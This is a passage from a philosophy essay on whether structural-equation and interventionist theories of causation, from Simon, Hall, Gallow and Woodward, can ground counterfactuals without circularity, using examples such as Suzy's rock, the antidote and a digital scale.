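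In earlier work, Kment used the same idea to explain which facts we hold fixed when we evaluate a counterfactual. A shared fact makes two worlds more similar only if it has the same explanation in both. The coin's landing heads has the same explanation whether or not you bet, so we hold it fixed. Jones wore his hat because of the bad weather. That explanation would not hold on a fine day, so his wearing the hat in a fine-weather world would not make that world more similar to ours.

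The gardener can't learn anything new about plants by imagining a seedling, but can work out the consequences of what they already know, as Simon's algorithm does for a set of equations. Lewis's objection to Hume's successors is harder for Kment to answer. Given the laws, the barometer's reading determines the pressure just as the pressure determines the reading, so Kment needs an account on which determination runs in only one direction.

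### What makes a structural equation true

We can ask what gives structural equations their direction. Gallow's *A Theory of Structural Determination* quotes Hitchcock, who regards a system of equations as a way to represent "a whole family of counterfactuals" and holds that the system is correct only if those counterfactuals are true. The equation for the bottle, for example, represents four counterfactuals, one for each combination of hits and misses. Yet Pearl's method uses equations to determine which counterfactuals are true. If the equations and the counterfactuals each depend on the other for their truth, the explanation is again circular.

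In 2007, Ned Hall defended a deflationary view on which the equations are only a convenient record of counterfactuals. This breaks the circle, because something else must then make the counterfactuals true. The record is still useful, since we can calculate from the equations for the rocks and the bottle that the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, even though no single equation contains that counterfactual. But on this view, replacing an equation is only a method of calculation. If closeness between worlds makes the counterfactuals true, we still have to settle which worlds are closest, and the coin bet is as difficult as before.

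The record may also omit something that matters for causation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the killer has changed his mind and never poisoned it. The man survives if there is no poison *or* there is an antidote. The equation for his survival has the same form as the equation for a bottle that two rocks hit at once, where either would have been enough to shatter it. Many people call both throws causes of the shattering, but hardly anyone would say that the antidote saved the man. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer reply that such models leave out variables, and that a fuller model would show the difference. But to add the right variables, we need to know more about the causal structure than we can learn from the original counterfactuals.

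Gallow's objection concerns modularity. His example is a digital scale whose display depends on the force you exert on it. Rezeroing the scale while you stand on it is an intervention on the display, but lifting you off is not, because it changes the display by changing the force. If somebody keeps you off by putting a dead five-pound rat on the scale, this also changes the relation between your force and the display, since the scale now shows five pounds more than it would from your force alone.

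To predict the result of an intervention, we need the other equations to still hold after it. Gallow argues that the counterfactual account has trouble guaranteeing this. One reason is that a counterfactual can be true in our world but not in the world the intervention would bring about.

On his own account, some variables determine another if their values are sufficient for its value within a certain region of possible worlds. He argues that this guarantees modularity and provides truth conditions for counterfactuals. The account depends heavily on how we choose the region. Within a region where every barometer works, the reading and the pressure are each sufficient for the other. If we could avoid concluding that the reading determines the pressure only by knowing which variable causes which, the account would not explain where causal direction comes from.

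Gallow still thinks that counterfactual theories are roughly right about what caused a particular event, which suggests a way to reconcile the two directions of explanation. Simon's causal order concerns how variables in a system depend on one another, while Lewis's definition concerns whether one event caused another, such as whether Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break. We can use Simon's order to judge counterfactuals about the bottle, then use those counterfactuals to decide who broke it. This is not circular, but it does not give Lewis the definition in noncausal terms that he wanted.

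### When a circle is harmless

James Woodward's account faces a similar charge of circularity. He explains "A causes B" by what would happen to B under an intervention on A, and his conditions for an intervention refer to causes. As Hoerl and colleagues explain, Woodward accepts that he has not defined causation in noncausal terms, but argues that the circle is not vicious, because those conditions do not refer to whether A causes B.

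Suppose a farmer draws lots to decide which plots get a new fertilizer. To interpret the harvest, the farmer has to know that the lots determined where the fertilizer went and had no other effect on the wheat. These are causal claims, but neither is the claim that fertilizer helps wheat grow. If someone doubts them, we can investigate, perhaps by checking whether workers trampled the plots they fertilized. That investigation will rely on further causal knowledge, and Woodward does not explain how anyone could acquire the first piece of it. His account is informative for people who already know some causes and want to find others.

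Simon's appeal to mechanisms that we can identify independently has a similar strength and limit. We can examine the glass for flaws and film the rocks in flight without first settling whether the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown her rock. But the idea of a mechanism is already causal, so Simon, like Woodward, can't define causation in noncausal terms.
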